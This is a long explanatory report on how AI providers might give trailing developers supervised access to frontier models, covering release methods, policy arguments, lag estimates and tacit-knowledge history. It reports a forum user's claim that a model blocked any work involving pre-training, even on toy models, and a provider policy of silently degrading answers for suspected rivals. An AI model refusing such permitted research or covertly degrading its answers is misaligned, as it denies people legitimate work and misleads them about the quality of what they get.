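# Supervised access to powerful AI systems for developers who cannot yet build comparable ones

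## What supervised access is and who asks for it

Under supervised access, a known outside party uses a powerful AI system on terms set by its owner, who limits and records the use and does not give the outsider unrestricted possession of the system. The owner, normally the company that built the system, is the provider, and the outsider is the recipient. Safety testers work under such terms and have produced the best record of them. This report focuses on developers as recipients. They may be companies, university groups or national projects that want to learn to build, test and manage powerful AI systems but cannot yet build one comparable to the provider's.

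Such a developer could gain a model or know-how. A finished model is a file, and anyone who reaches the file can copy it in hours. Know-how comes slowly, from practice and from working with people who already have it, and documents convey only part of it. A provider may be willing to share its know-how but not to let the developer copy its model.

Suppose a national laboratory has some AI chips and forty researchers. Its government wants it to become competent with frontier models, the most capable of the day, but it lacks both the computing power and the experienced staff to train one. The director writes to a frontier company and asks to "work with" its best model. That could mean website accounts for the forty researchers, permission to retrain the model on the laboratory's own data, a copy of the model on the laboratory's machines, or a year of the company's engineers working alongside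 the laboratory's. The company would answer each of these requests differently, so the director needs to know what the options are.

### Weights, training and interfaces

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that runs them. During pre-training, the long first phase of training, the developer's software feeds the model huge amounts of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It does this repeatedly on thousands of chips. During post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout the process.

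Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had about 1.5 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about three gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Frontier models are also files, but they are far larger and need racks of specialised hardware to run.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task, such as reading the laboratory's instrument logs. Distillation trains one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Most outsiders reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the provider's servers and get text back while the weights stay on those servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then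 download the model, run it, retrain it, and remove its safeguards, which are the refusals and filters that providers add against misuse.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The company published a version with 124 million weights in February 2019, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. It feared that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, and wanted time to look for such misuse. Meanwhile, four academic partners (Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin) studied the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface to the larger versions, or both. The agreements took extensive negotiation. During the staged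 release, students at two universities replicated GPT-2, and one group published its version. OpenAI concluded that withholding the model would not keep it from motivated actors who could rebuild it themselves.

With GPT-3, OpenAI (2020) changed its method, offering the model through an API and keeping the weights. It gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could adjust or withdraw access if a use proved harmful. Customers needed approval, and the applications they built had to pass a review before going live. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was, who its end users were and how the customer would deal with risks. A separate programme for academics drew tens of thousands of applicants but started with very few researchers.

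*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this practice into a general idea. A model is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can let people use the tool while withholding the information. Structured access therefore needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the system. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the system or building another like it.

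By that standard Shevlane counts the GPT-3 API as an early example and the staged release of GPT-2 as something else, "selective disclosure". OpenAI had held back the larger models for a time, but the smaller ones were weaker at everything, harmless tasks included, and nobody could control what people did with them after downloading. He thinks withholding pieces of information rarely works for software. Researchers at Microsoft once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code that produces text. Users either could do nothing with it or found a substitute for the missing code online and could do everything. (The secure interface for GPT-2's academic partners looks much closer to structured access than the staged release around it.)

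Supervised access is a narrower term than structured access, which also covers a member of the public typing into a web page. Supervised access requires a known party whose use the provider limits and records.

Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developers. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model spreads less power than people assume, because someone who downloads it can use it as they like but gains no say over what others do with it. This is a reasonable point about the general public, but it is less reassuring for a developer who is behind. Under structured access, that developer can't use the model freely, and has no say over how others use it unless the agreement grants one.

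### What the provider can still control

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways to release a generative AI system in six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. Separately, a provider can gate access at several of these levels by choosing who gets it. Supervised access is gated and mostly falls between a public API and a downloadable model.

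| Arrangement | What the outsider has | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Announcements, perhaps a product with the model inside | Everything |
| Public website or API | Answers, sometimes fine-tuning | Monitor, set quotas, change safeguards, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Supervised access | Answers or something deeper, for a named party and an agreed purpose | All of the above, and choose the people, the work and the depth |
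| Gated download | A copy of the weights, under an agreement | Choose the first recipients and enforce the agreement in court |
| Open weights | A copy for anyone with the hardware | Publish licence terms and improve the next model |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | The same, while others can also repeat the training |

A provider gives up much of its control when it lets users download a model, because it can no longer reliably revoke access as it could with a hosted model. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical control because researchers share things within their circles without the provider seeing, though she grants that gating is still a barrier. Hosting can also fail, as when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and the weights leaked twelve days later.

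A copy on the recipient's premises can still be restricted. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that it was running o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models, on its own Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. Control over such a copy depends on the hardware, the contract and the guards as well as the software.

The step from open weights to a fully open release matters more to a would-be builder than to most users. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) points out that "open source" often means publishing the weights and architecture but withholding other components, and that the benefits and risks depend on which components are released. Weights are the result of training, and Solaiman separately lists what helps someone repeat it: the training code, the configuration settings, and the measurements that engineers log during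 the run.

A single scale from closed to open can mislead for the same reason. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, object that it suggests usefulness rises with openness, which need not be true. They propose describing access by the part of the model on offer, what the outsider may do with it, and who the outsider is. Instead of requesting "access to the model", which is too vague for a provider to price and then accept or refuse, the laboratory's director could use this template to request "the weights, for fine-tuning through an interface but not for download, for forty named researchers".

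### Using, testing, adapting and building

A recipient may want expertise in using, testing, adapting or building powerful systems. This division is the reference's own. It is useful because each kind of expertise requires different access, and a recipient can be strong in one but lack another.

Using a system means getting good work out of it. Most of the access American national laboratories now receive is for this purpose. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), OpenAI promised $4 million worth of Codex, its coding tool, to about 2,000 researchers under the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI in science. It also promised discounted API use, and early access to some models for trusted laboratory leaders. Researchers can learn a lot about designing workflows and checking results this way, without seeing the models' weights.

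Misha Laskin, chief executive of Reflection AI, thinks access to a closed model is not enough. In Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), he said that scientific discovery on a closed model would be like doing rocket science while only getting to look at the rocket. He has a commercial interest in this view, because his company supplies open-weight models to the same laboratories, though it had not yet publicly released a frontier one when he spoke in May 2026. The analogy suits people who study or modify models, but a materials scientist who wants help with simulation code does not need to inspect the model's internals.

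Testing means finding out what a system can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. A commenter under *Model access for third parties*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes studying AI systems from using them to speed up other work, and notes that studying them depends much more on fine-tuning and on seeing the model's internals. How deep a tester's access needs to be is a separate decision.

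Adapting a model means changing it to suit a purpose. Developers usually start by fine-tuning through an API, which has limits. Salamanca, speaking for the French developer Mistral AI in VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*, said that this gets customers to a proof of concept and that AI scientists today use much more advanced tools. Amazon says that light customisation of a closed model barely integrates an organisation's expertise, and that further training of an open-weight model without its original data risks damaging basic skills such as following instructions. Both firms were promoting a remedy, but the risk of losing skills is real.

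Building means producing a capable model from the start, which includes choosing the data, running thousands of chips together and having the judgement to notice when a training run is going wrong. Structured access works against a recipient who wants to build, since its reproduction controls exist to keep users from learning enough to make their own version. Shevlane did not have builders in mind, and argues in a companion essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, that academics are falling behind on computing power and would do better to study large models than to compete in making them. A government that wants a domestic industry will not accept that advice, and its provider will have to decide which reproduction controls to relax.

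### Who the recipients are

Start-ups usually want to adapt or build models quickly. Some do much of this without anyone's permission. The start-up Thinking Machines, for example, used data from existing open models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of its first model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Laboratories some months behind the frontier already know how to train models and want the refinements they lack, so they are the recipients that providers have the most commercial reason to refuse.

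Universities have students to teach but are short of computing power. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the company gives classes $250 of credit per student to train open-weight models on its hosted service. Students can use this credit to practice adapting existing models. At least one large open project, BigScience, has given researchers practice in building a model. More than a thousand of them, in over thirty working groups, made the language model BLOOM and documented the process.

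Governments of countries without a frontier developer want assurance that access will last. Leicht argued in *Cut Off* in May 2026 that they should not count on it. Anthropic had just offered its cybersecurity model Mythos to a limited group of US-based corporations, and no allied governments were among the partners. Leicht expects access to tighten further because of fear of misuse and distillation, scarce computing power and American policy, and concludes that these countries should keep some ability to build their own systems in reserve. This is a forecast, though the Mythos release is consistent with it.

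These parties want something somewhat different from what a safety evaluator wants. An evaluator has a question about one model, often before its release, and may need the version with the fewest safeguards, but only until the question is answered. A developer needs access that lasts through several projects, learns more from how a model was made than from a copy with few safeguards, and may become a competitor. Most writing on access has focused on the needs of evaluators and the general public. Nardo's LessWrong post *Third-party model access* defines the "model access gap" as the difference between what a frontier company's employees can use and what outsiders can, and names as outsiders safety researchers, auditors and others "trying to make the future go well". The causes it gives also affect developers. Companies withhold their best models or release them late, add safeguards, charge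 high prices, and keep their best techniques for getting results to themselves.

### What exists for developers who are behind

As of October 2026, programmes expressly for developers who are behind are hard to find, and the closest equivalents are commercial services. Singapore's DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation with more than 1,800 engineers and scientists, most resembles the laboratory with forty researchers, though it is much larger. It needed to train its own multilingual language models from scratch and run them entirely on its own premises. Mistral AI reports that DSO used Forge, Mistral's system for training custom models, and got direct access to its expertise in one type of model architecture, which a DSO scientist credits with speeding up the work. This is a supplier's account of a satisfied customer, and it doesn't show how much DSO's staff could now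 do without Mistral.

Amazon's cloud business sells something similar called Nova Forge, which has been generally available since 2 December 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). The user guide, AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, describes a service that gives subscribers checkpoints from every phase of the Nova models' training, lets them mix their own data with Amazon's, and provides "push-button recipes" for training. Few outsiders get to work with a closed model's early checkpoints, and a research group could learn a good deal from them. The recipes make training easier, but they also spare the group the decisions it came to learn how to make.

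Ordinary access to the strongest public models may also exclude the relevant work. In the LessWrong discussion, one user reported that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic announced in June 2026, blocked anything involving pre-training, even on toy models. Another had used about two million tokens (the word fragments providers count to measure use) on experiments with small networks and met no refusals, so it is unclear how consistently the model blocks such work. Vetted users can apply to have cybersecurity safeguards relaxed, but a third commenter could not recall any equivalent for AI research and development.

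## Deciding whether to give access at all

A provider that receives the laboratory director's letter has little precedent to follow, so it must draw on the wider dispute over who should be able to use the strongest models. Some arguments from that dispute apply less well than others to a would-be builder, and some that favour giving access to a safety researcher count against giving it to a builder.

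### What access could achieve

The argument for access that applies most specifically to developers is that it lets them learn before they have a powerful system of their own. A laboratory that intends to build one will have to test it, contain it and judge whether it is fit for use. If its staff first practise on the provider's model, someone more experienced can catch their early mistakes. Otherwise they will practise on their own system, with nobody to ask. This argument is persuasive if the laboratory is going to build a powerful system anyway. If it is undecided, a successful year with the provider's model could persuade its government to pay for a training run. The argument also assumes that working with someone else's system teaches people to manage their own, which depends a lot on how the provider organises the work.

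In their June 2026 essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez argue that regulation will fail while expertise stays inside the frontier companies. They want new public-interest institutions that draw on the companies for money, computing power and knowledge, and that train both researchers and policymakers. A national laboratory could be one such institution, but its advice would be worth less if the provider could end its access after an unwelcome finding. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge this problem, saying that outside access isn't fully impartial while the companies decide who gets it, what they may study and when it ends.

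Access could also let more people work on safety. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, warned that closed releases made it hard to give outsiders enough access for important safety research. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that companies promise at least ten thousand outside researchers heavily monitored API access to every model still in internal use. He expects that a company whose AI matches the best human experts at every cognitive task will keep it secret for some months, and that only a few dozen people will be responsible for checking whether it is trustworthy. The outside researchers would do red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems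 pursue the goals people intend.

Kokotajlo thinks this and his other transparency measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He doesn't derive the range, but it includes the ratio of ten thousand people to a few dozen, which is a few hundred. He used to believe openness would worsen the race between developers, but he now thinks rivals are racing about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government would find out about a secret project anyway. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he isn't confident in any particular set of policies.

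Readers of the proposal raised two objections. One was that it would speed up other American companies and the makers of open models, who would see which research directions work, use that to raise money, and distil the models. A defender answered that people in the industry mostly know what is happening already. The critic thought the disagreement might depend on the size of the speed-up, for which neither side had an estimate. The other objection was misuse, since companies have been reluctant to give academics even their existing models without safeguards. The critic largely dropped this objection, agreeing that monitoring could work well with a cap on each researcher's tokens and human auditors for about 0.1% of transcripts. If ten thousand researchers each held twenty sessions a day, auditors would read two hundred transcripts a day, which is feasible.

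Kokotajlo limits both the amount of access and its purpose. Admitting ten thousand academics on these terms is easier than admitting forty people who want to build powerful AI systems. A developer who accepted that purpose would get good practice in testing models but little help with training them.

Another argument for access is that it spreads power. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, warns of a "permissioned frontier" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. His example is a policy that let Anthropic silently degrade its model's answers for people who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. Providers also have an interest in who gets access. According to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from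 picking the winners*, nearly all the start-ups in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, depended on models from three firms, and those firms also sell their own applications.

Supervised access does little to shift power away from the provider. It lets more people work with frontier models, but the provider still chooses who they are and gains leverage over any recipient that builds its work around the provider's model. A recipient gains power from access only if it could continue its work after the access ends. Konwinski proposes going further, with a research commons that has its own frontier-scale computing power as well as access to the best models.

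The remaining argument is about allies and poorer countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies three motives behind calls to share AI's benefits internationally: growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the states that host frontier companies. A host state can offer access in return for a partner's help with export controls or its acceptance of safety standards. It can also threaten to withdraw access to get its way on other issues, which would undermine the aim of a country that wanted more independence. The paper also suggests that special efforts to share benefits may be unnecessary, because markets could spread them widely and quickly without such efforts. People in most countries can already use the main chatbots, although this helps a materials scientist more than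 someone who wants to learn to train a model.

### What a few months' delay is worth

Outsiders who are refused access to a model can often use a similar one a few months later. Cleo Nardo's LessWrong post *Model access for third parties* argues that this delay does little harm today but could do a great deal in the future. Nardo expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and uses figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast by Kokotajlo's group, to show the effect of that delay. Each figure is a speed-up, the number of times faster AI software research goes with AI help than without. The ratios in this table come from dividing those figures.

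| Date and milestone | Insiders | Outsiders 3 months behind | Ratio | Outsiders 6 months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, AI automates coding | 2.8 | 2 (a guess) | 1.4 | 1.5 (a guess) | 1.9 |
| February 2029, AI matches top experts | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 190 |

In February 2029, insiders work 84 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders three months behind work 9 times as fast. By May, insiders work 1,700 times as fast and outsiders 84 times. The delay is still three months, but insiders have gone from being about 9 times as fast as outsiders to about 20 times.

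An outsider three months behind has the speed-up that insiders had three months earlier, so the numbers also form a single series for insiders: 3.3 in August 2028, 9 in November, 84 in February and 1,700 in May. The speed-up multiplies by 2.7 over the first three months, by 9 over the next three and by 20 over the last three. Under ordinary exponential growth, it would multiply by the same factor each time, and a three-month delay would always leave outsiders behind by the same proportion. The argument therefore depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

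Whether growth will accelerate like this is very uncertain. METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, criticises the AI Futures model on this point in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One parameter in the model controls whether that length grows superexponentially, and changing it could move the date at which AI automates coding from 2028 to 2049. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects smaller speed-ups beforehand. Nardo's figures of 9 and 20 are much less secure than the direction of the argument, which could still hold because any acceleration increases what is lost through a fixed delay.

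Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders will concentrate on work where AI helps less than it does in software research. That correction applies less to a developer, whose work is software research. A developer with few chips would still fall well short of 84-fold, since coming up with ideas and writing code faster doesn't help much without enough hardware to run the experiments.

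The post leaves out trailing laboratories. Nardo hasn't thought about them much, and says they raise thorny issues that third parties do not and presumably have less to gain, because they have models of their own. The second reason is weak for the forty researchers, who have no comparable model. The thorny issues remain, and they are worse if a few months of model progress are worth a factor of 9, as in the table, because a provider that shares its internal model with a developer then hands over most of its lead. Nardo lists the downsides of closing the gap among the questions still to answer.

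### What access could cost

Access helps a rival more when the rival is already close to the frontier. A laboratory some months behind can improve its own model fairly soon by distilling the provider's model or using it for research. Leicht reports that some of the "fast followers", six to nine months behind, owe part of their success to distillation, and he argues that a developer can't recover its research costs if others copy the result within six months. The laboratory with forty researchers doesn't pose this threat by itself, and a provider that logs and caps its use would probably notice the volume of questions that distillation takes. The provider should worry more that the laboratory's knowledge might reach a government that decides to fund a much larger project, or a commercial partner closer to the frontier.

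Misuse is easier to control among known recipients than among the general public, because the provider can monitor a named group and shut it out. Each additional user is still another person who might abuse the model or lose a password. A commenter on Nardo's post thinks companies will want to rely less on trusting their staff, and so will build interfaces anyway that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's level of access. The commenter expects that a company could then admit about one outsider for every five employees with access without adding much risk. This is one person's judgement, and companies have yet to build such interfaces.

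Refusing access to prevent misuse also achieves less if the same ability soon appears in a model that anyone can download. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones. Defenders of open models say they help to stop attacks, but a critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In July 2026, 235 companies signed an open letter in favour of open weights, which warned that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of the signatories profit from open models, but the warning is also a fair argument for letting competent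 outsiders examine closed ones.

Limited computing capacity is a more ordinary obstacle, and for a large recipient it may be the decisive one. Unlike conventional software, which costs its seller almost nothing to copy, a frontier model needs expensive chips for every answer, so, as Leicht points out, serving one customer means not serving another. He doesn't expect efficiency gains to help those who need the best model, because they will make today's abilities cheap next year, but next year's best model may cost even more to run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Because capacity is scarce, Leicht expects access to come in stages, going first to the American security agencies, then to trusted American firms, and then to customers who pass strict background checks.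 Everyone else would have only limited products until the next generation arrived.

There is a good argument that access won't stay so narrow. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred companies approved by the US government. A model earns well only until competitors catch up, so each week of delay costs its developer money. This makes broad sales likely, but it doesn't make it likely that a foreign laboratory will get an unreleased model, or a year of deep access at a price it can pay.

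A government can bargain for access in ways that a laboratory can't. Leicht suggests that American allies offer cheap energy and other good terms for data centres in return for contractual guarantees of frontier access. If an American company broke its promise, it would lose the power supply to an expensive data centre. He thinks the arrangement would also discourage Washington from cutting allies off, because the companies would lobby to protect their investments. The ally would first have to secure its data centres well enough for a provider to put model weights in them.

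The last drawback is that safety skills also help developers build more capable systems. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training, partly to make AI systems follow human wishes. It then became a standard way of making chatbots useful enough to sell. Similarly, to learn whether a model can do something dangerous, a tester has to get the best performance out of it, and the methods for doing so (fine-tuning, better tools, better instructions) also improve its performance on other tasks. Asawa and Gonzalez want institutions whose researchers can both advance capabilities and study safety, so the overlap suits them. A provider deciding whether to give access to a potential competitor will see it differently, and it shouldn't assume that a programme is harmless because it is described as safety work.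 Some skills, such as deciding when to stop a deployment, keeping an incident log and running an independent review, do improve safety much more than they improve a model.

Providers may also have less respectable reasons to refuse. The LessWrong post *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* suggests that companies fear headlines about researchers getting a model to do frightening things. Safety researchers routinely publish such findings, while a developer who wants to keep its access has reason to stay quiet. This may make providers more willing to give developers access, but the public is worse off when the findings go unreported.

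### Sharing the benefits, or building together

A provider that finds access too risky can still share what the model produces. Dennis and colleagues distinguish sharing the resources for development, sharing access to systems, and sharing the money. A company or its government could pay for health and education applications, or give up part of its profits, without giving anyone access to the model. They consider digital infrastructure and applications aimed at the United Nations' development goals promising and low-risk enough for interested governments to start now. This suits a country that wants better clinics, but the laboratory's researchers would only use finished applications and would not learn how to test or build such a system. The sharing that would teach them most includes talent and information about training procedures, which a provider most wants to protect.

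The recipient's government could instead build a frontier system jointly with other countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that mid-sized economies otherwise face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they buy frontier systems from the United States or China, the seller can restrict the service, copy sensitive data or dictate terms. If they hold back, they fall behind in industry, science and defence. The memo favours a partnership because members can split the cost of training a model, which stays the same however many countries use it, although the cost of running the model rises with every user. The memo projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion and $3 billion in 2025.

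The partners would start far behind the United States. The memo counts about 79,000 top-end chips (in equivalents of Nvidia's H100) in the other G7 countries in October 2025, against roughly 1.08 million in the United States. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, which would greatly increase the partners' supply if they open on time. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the memo finds that 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is optimistic, since it includes people who have left those countries and may not want to return.

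The memo also mentions that Meta, despite having plenty of chips and data, seems to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. A partnership of governments would have the same shortage of researchers, and fewer chips. Supervised access could help by giving the partners' staff some experience while the data centres are being built, so the partners could pursue both options. A frontier company would have to be willing to help train a future rival's staff, and would probably want something substantial in return.

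### How long an access decision matters

Refusing or agreeing to give access matters for less time if an open-weight model will soon match the provider's model. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at around three months.

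Estimates of the lag are higher for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from September 2026, and six to seven months for cyber skills in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in its own cyber tests, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model. For a bank or a hospital network, even four months of early access could be worth a lot.

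These averages probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also notes that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose bugs can lower the scores. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) objects to treating the gap as one number, because this hides which abilities open models have caught up on. A recipient should check how far open models lag on the work it has in mind.

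A model already on public sale can be matched in roughly four to eight months. The low end is Epoch's figure, and the high end doubles it to allow for the benchmark problem. This range also covers the cyber results. An unreleased model takes longer to match. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically announce a frontier ability three to nine months after it first appears internally, and adding that guess gives seven to seventeen months. On these estimates, the recipient of a one-year agreement for a public model could download the same abilities before the agreement ended, and slow negotiations could use up most of the advantage before work began.

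The estimate assumes that developers will keep releasing strong open models. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to press for an end to such releases once the models become dangerous enough, in which case the lag would grow. The estimate also measures only what finished models can do, not the know-how behind them, so advice from the provider's engineers could stay valuable long after the model had lost its advantage. And if progress accelerates as in Nardo's table, a four-month lag in 2029 will leave an outsider much further behind than the same lag does now.

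### Questions for the decider, in order

The order matters because an answer to one of the early questions can settle the matter before anyone pays for a security review.

1. **What should the recipient be able to do afterwards that it can't do now?** If it wants only results, such as better simulation code or a medical application, an ordinary commercial service or a grant for the application will do.
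2. **Could it learn this on an open-weight model?** Compare the open models that will exist when the agreement would start, not those available when the letter arrives. If one is good enough, the recipient may need the provider's teachers more than its model.
3. **What will the recipient do if the answer is no?** It might build alone, go to another provider, join a multinational project or give up. The case for teaching safe handling is strongest if it will build anyway.
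4. **Whom could this speed up, and by how much?** Include the recipient's funders and partners. A recipient months behind the frontier needs a much better reason than one that can't yet train a large model.
5. **What could someone do with this access that public and open models don't already allow?** Assume that a member of staff turns hostile or loses a password, and count only the limits that the provider can enforce.
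6. **Can the provider keep its promise for the whole term?** It needs spare computing capacity and its government's permission, which it can lose at short notice, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. If it can't guarantee the term, the recipient should know before it stakes a national programme on the arrangement.

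## What can be copied and what has to be learned

A provider that decides to help the laboratory needs to know how much of its own expertise would come with a copy of the model and how much the laboratory's staff would still have to learn.

### What comes with the weights

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, the size of Mistral Large 4, fills 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits, at one byte per weight. A line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer it in 2 hours 20 minutes. At two bytes per weight the transfer takes twice as long, and on a ten-gigabit line it takes a tenth as long.

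The copy is identical to the original, which stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the copying. The owner also can't recall the copy. It can demand that the holder delete the file but can't confirm that no other copy exists.

| What the provider has | Does it come with the weights? |
|---|---|
| Use of the model | Yes, if the holder has enough chips and the software to run it |
| The ability to adapt it | Yes, including by removing its safeguards |
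| The ability to study it | Yes, though the numbers don't explain themselves |
| Training data | No, apart from fragments that the model may repeat |
| Training methods | Mostly no: the model's structure is visible, but the settings, the order of training and the failed experiments aren't |
| Chips, power and the systems for large training runs | No |
| Experienced staff | No |
| The next model | No |

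If the forty researchers had this file and enough chips, they could use the model within days. They could learn a fair amount by fine-tuning it and examining its internals. But they would know little more than before about choosing training data or rescuing a failing run, and they would be behind again once the provider released a better model.

### Learning to build a laser

Sociologists of science use the term tacit knowledge for know-how that is not passed on by copying. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* cites two of them, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who distinguish it from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and send to strangers, for example as a computer file. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into that form, and perhaps nobody can. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Aaron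 Dennis recalls that the chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". By these definitions a model's weights are explicit knowledge, since any computer can copy them, even though nobody fully understands them.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how know-how spread among physicists who were building the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The laser suited his purpose because it either works or doesn't. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In summer 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version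 could build another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent someone to work there. Many of them failed after a first visit and had to go back. Two attempts failed because the person giving the advice had all the details but had never built the laser.

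Part of the trouble was that the builders didn't know which details mattered. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally leave a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Advice could also be too strict. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

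Some of the missing knowledge was secret. Physicists who felt they were competing would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. One told Collins that he gave "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A recipient can't easily tell whether its teachers are unable to explain something or prefer not to. An agreement can help with deliberate withholding by listing the subjects that the provider's engineers may discuss freely.

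The most generous British laboratory was also the most advanced, and Collins attributes its openness to its having little to fear from the others. That should encourage a laboratory far behind the frontier. But teaching took up the experts' time. Enquiries became a burden on the British laboratory, and one of the laser's inventors said requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development work for a full year.

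Collins acknowledges that he chose an unusually suitable case. The field was new, so few of the physicists had learned the relevant skills as students, and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. He also accepts that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. The written instructions were improving too. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from a later article that gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though its staff had telephoned the authors before starting. Collins didn't yet know whether the laboratory would succeed.

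Collins later reported a much longer delay in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Russians had measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy, and Western scientists did not repeat the measurements until 1999, some 20 years later. He attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Rebuilding the bomb

Nuclear weapons programmes had far more money than the laser builders, and some started with another country's plans. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge was crucial to these programmes too. They say that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

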